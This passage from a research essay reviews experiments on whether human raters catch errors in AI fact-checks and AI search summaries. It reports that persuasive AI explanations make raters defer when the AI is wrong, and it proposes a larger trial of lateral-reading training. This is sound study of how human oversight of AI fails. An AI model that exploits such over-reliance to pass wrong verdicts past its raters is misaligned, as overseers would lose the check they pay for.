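Two published descriptions suggest that companies ask less than this of the people who rate language models. OpenAI did not require WebGPT's labellers to do any research of their own. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's raters had to research whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate, either online or with material from an AI assistant. The assistant's display included a warning that its evidence "might still be untrustworthy, insufficient, or irrelevant", but the description of the task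 has no separate step in which raters look up who published the evidence. Other companies, or other projects at these two, may have stricter instructions.

Google's rule for search raters would be fairly easy to borrow, but following it would take time. DeepMind's first group of raters got through about 25 sentences an hour, or one every 2.4 minutes, and a background check on even one source could take up much of that.

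### Showing a verdict or showing the evidence

A company can speed up the work by giving raters an AI assistant. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant. The company would then be paying for a human check it wasn't getting. Researchers call this over-reliance, which means trusting an AI system when it is wrong.

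In an early experiment measuring how serious the problem could be, Si, Goyal and colleagues asked 80 online workers to decide whether claims were true (*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, 2023). Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles to fool readers. Each worker judged 20 claims, half of them true, and saw one of five displays. Some displays included explanations from the summer 2023 version of ChatGPT, which read ten Wikipedia passages and gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims. The table shows how often the workers were right.

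| What workers saw | All claims | When ChatGPT was right | When ChatGPT was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% | – |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | – | 73% | 56% | – |
| Passages and ChatGPT's explanation | – | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |

People who read ChatGPT's explanations were about as accurate overall as people who read the passages, and they spent a minute and a half less on each claim. But when ChatGPT was wrong, they did worse than people who saw only the claim. They were also slightly less accurate overall than ChatGPT alone.

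Showing people the passages next to the explanation did not clearly help them catch ChatGPT's mistakes. Their accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong rose from 35% to 43%, which could be due to chance, and the time saving disappeared. This matters for AI search tools, which often show a finished answer with links beside it.

About 41% of the people who caught a wrong explanation without seeing the passages noticed that it contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT called a claim about Charles Evans Hughes's death and burial false, then gave details that confirmed it. Checking an explanation for contradictions is vertical reading, and it works only when the mistake is visible in the explanation itself.

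Better models make the choice between verdicts and evidence harder. If a model's verdicts are right a share *a* of the time, and people react as they did in this experiment, their accuracy is

*with explanations: 0.87a + 0.35(1 − a)*

*with passages: 0.79a + 0.54(1 − a)*

People judge more claims correctly with explanations than with passages once the model's accuracy, *a*, exceeds about 70%. If a model is right on 950 of 1,000 claims, people who read its explanations would catch about 18 of its 50 mistakes, while people who read passages would catch 27. But the passage readers would also reject about 200 of the 950 correct verdicts, compared with about 124 for the explanation readers. An overseer looking for rare, serious errors might accept the extra false alarms, though someone checking trivia would not.

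The experiment was small, with 16 people per display, and all the evidence came from Wikipedia. It therefore tested whether people can use evidence from a generally reliable source, but not whether they can decide if a source deserves their trust.

### Nine versions of an assistant

Jain and colleagues ran a larger experiment with evidence from the open web. They took 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users and had high-quality raters label each as accurate or inaccurate. They built an AI fact-checker that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict. It does this 50 times per sentence. The system's final answer is the most common verdict, and its confidence is the share of valid runs that agree with that verdict.

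The AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Individual human raters were right on 75.1%, and a majority vote among several raters was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, humans were right more often than the AI, 71.3% to 60.5%. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences, so the gain might be a little smaller on new ones.

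They next tested whether the assistant could help people with the hard sentences, even though it was worse at them than people were. One group worked alone, and nine other groups saw different parts of the assistant's output. Only one display clearly improved average accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3% on the 280 sentences. It showed search results and selected quotations without the AI's reasoning or verdict.

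When the AI's hidden verdict was right, raters with this evidence were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for those working alone. When the verdict was wrong, raters with the evidence were right 64.0% of the time and those working alone 61.5%, so the evidence did no detectable harm. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did better when the AI was right, at 84% to 86%, but significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

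Both experiments also tested showing people opposing arguments, which Nakano and colleagues had suggested for WebGPT. In both, people relied less on wrong verdicts but also lost much of the benefit of right ones. In the DeepMind experiment, raters had to read twice as much text as with the next longest display, and some may have given up. The assistant also had not been trained to argue both sides, so better debates might help more.

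Showing evidence without a verdict is closer to lateral reading, since raters see what other pages say before they decide. But the AI still chooses the queries and the quotations. If eight of its results copied one press release, a rater might take them for eight independent sources. The experiment measured whether raters judged the sentence correctly, not whether they noticed such copies.

### Practice made the assistant less useful

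Jain and colleagues later repeated the task with people from the same pool, who had gained more practice. Unaided accuracy on all 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence from the assistant no longer helped on the hard sentences, and raters did significantly worse with the assistant's full output, including its verdict and confidence, than without help.

This makes another of their results look less impressive. In an intermediate round, they combined the AI's confident verdicts with judgements from people who had seen its evidence, and reached 91.3%. They compare this with the 89.3% that people working alone reached in the first round. But many of the later raters had done the task before. Combining the AI's verdicts in the same way with judgements from practised raters who worked without help gave 90.3%, so practice may account for about half of the two-point gain.

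The raters' results may have improved because they got better at searching or at applying the labels, because the weaker raters left, or because they took more care. In the final round, raters completed about 13 sentences an hour, half as many as in the first. This average includes people who also had an assistant's output to read, so it doesn't show exactly how much longer the unaided raters took. Extra time could still plausibly explain the improvement, since the British adults whom Panizza and colleagues paid for correct answers also spent longer and did better.

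For an employer, the results suggest a display that helps beginners may hold back experienced raters. They also suggest testing raters on cases where the assistant is wrong, because average accuracy can hide how raters perform on those cases.

### Search tools that coach their users

A tool could teach people to find evidence instead of giving it to them. In *Can You Tell Me?*, Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot, called a copilot, that refuses to answer the user's question. It asks the user questions and suggests strategies such as lateral reading and SIFT. The copilot can't see the user's searches, so it can respond only to what the user types into the chat.

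In the trial, 261 people each had to find out whether a medical treatment works. The three questions were whether antioxidants help with female infertility, whether melatonin helps with jet lag, and whether traction helps with lower back pain. The researchers took the correct answers (no, yes and no) from Cochrane reviews, which pool the results of medical trials.

One group saw ordinary search results. A second group also saw a summary at the top of the page, written by an AI that the researchers had instructed to give the wrong answer. The third group saw the same kind of summary and also had the copilot beside the results.

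| What people had | Answered correctly | Opened at least one result | Average confidence (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results only | 65.9% | 85.2% | 5.33 |
| Results and a wrong AI summary | 43.2% | 64.2% | 5.27 |
| Results, a wrong summary and the copilot | 52.2% | 42.4% | 5.08 |

The wrong summary lowered accuracy a lot, yet people who had seen it were about as confident as those who hadn't. The copilot may have restored some of the lost accuracy, but by a simple test, a gap as large as the nine points between the last two rows would arise by chance about a quarter of the time if the copilot made no difference. Bink and colleagues write that the copilot group's accuracy matched that of people with search results only. The difference between those two groups was nearly 14 points, which is too large to call a match even though it was not statistically significant under the study's strict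 threshold.

The third column suggests that things went wrong because the copilot took up time people could have spent doing what it recommended. Almost everyone used it, most of them before searching, and their conversations lasted three minutes on average in a study designed to take seven. They then opened fewer pages than anyone else. People who opened at least one result were right 62% of the time, compared with 40% for those who opened none, though careful people may be more likely to open pages anyway.

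Some users liked being made to think, but others wanted an answer, and one complained, "if i knew that i wouldnt need you". Another user told the copilot that a secure web connection was a sign of a trustworthy site. Lateral reading should replace surface rules like this one.

The search results were also misleading. Snippets with only a yes answer were about twice as common as those with only a no, and when people's first click was on one of these two kinds, it was on a yes 97% of the time. Across all three groups, 89% correctly answered the melatonin question, where the answer is yes, compared with 42% for antioxidants and 33% for traction. A person who left the AI summary and counted the search results could easily have reached the wrong conclusion, and looking for a Cochrane review would have been a better strategy.

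In *Seek and You Shall Find*, the same team (Bink, Risius and colleagues, 2026) tried something less demanding, showing short tips beside the search results at particular moments. The first tip helps users with unfamiliar terms. The second appears after the first query, suggests adding words such as "systematic review" and offers ready-made queries to click on. The third appears if the user opens nothing for 20 seconds and explains why snippets can mislead. The fourth appears when the user returns from a page and recommends comparing it with others.

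In a trial with 170 people and six health questions, people given the tips made an average of 1.96 queries and viewed 2.64 results, compared with 1.12 queries and 1.30 results for those without them. But about the same share answered correctly, 73.0% with the tips and 73.2% without. The researchers report that people with the tips did better on the harder questions and slightly worse on the easier ones. Only about a dozen people with the tips answered each question, so one person's answer could change a question's result by around eight percentage points. The differences between harder and easier questions are therefore weak evidence.

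People could use the tips without stopping for a conversation, which avoided the copilot's main drawback. But looking at more pages did not make people more accurate, just as many students learned to leave a website and still misjudged it. This second trial also included no AI answers, so it can't show whether the tips would help people resist wrong ones.

### The missing trial

None of these studies taught overseers lateral reading and then measured how well they judged AI output. The copilot trial comes closest, but it gave people a few minutes of advice while they worked, and it scored their answers to a medical question. Jain and colleagues measured how well people judged AI-written sentences but didn't teach a method. Laflen's students used lateral reading on ChatGPT's definitions, but the study had no comparison group.

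A trial that did both would need to give the comparison group the same amount of practice, since DeepMind's raters improved without a course. Some of the answers they judge should cite invented references, some should accurately report a front group's website, and some should link to several copies of one press release. Others should be correct and cite plain-looking but reliable sources, so that raters can't succeed by rejecting everything.

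It would have to be larger than most of the experiments described here. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *g* at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about

*2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / g²*

people. Fendt and colleagues found an average effect of 0.29 on how well people judge credibility, which would require about 190 people per group. If the true effect is only 0.2, the number rises to about 390. DeepMind had around 470 people in each experiment of its final round, so a large AI company could run such a trial with the raters it already pays. It should test them again after at least two weeks, because the German adults who learned lateral reading no longer had a detectable advantage by then.
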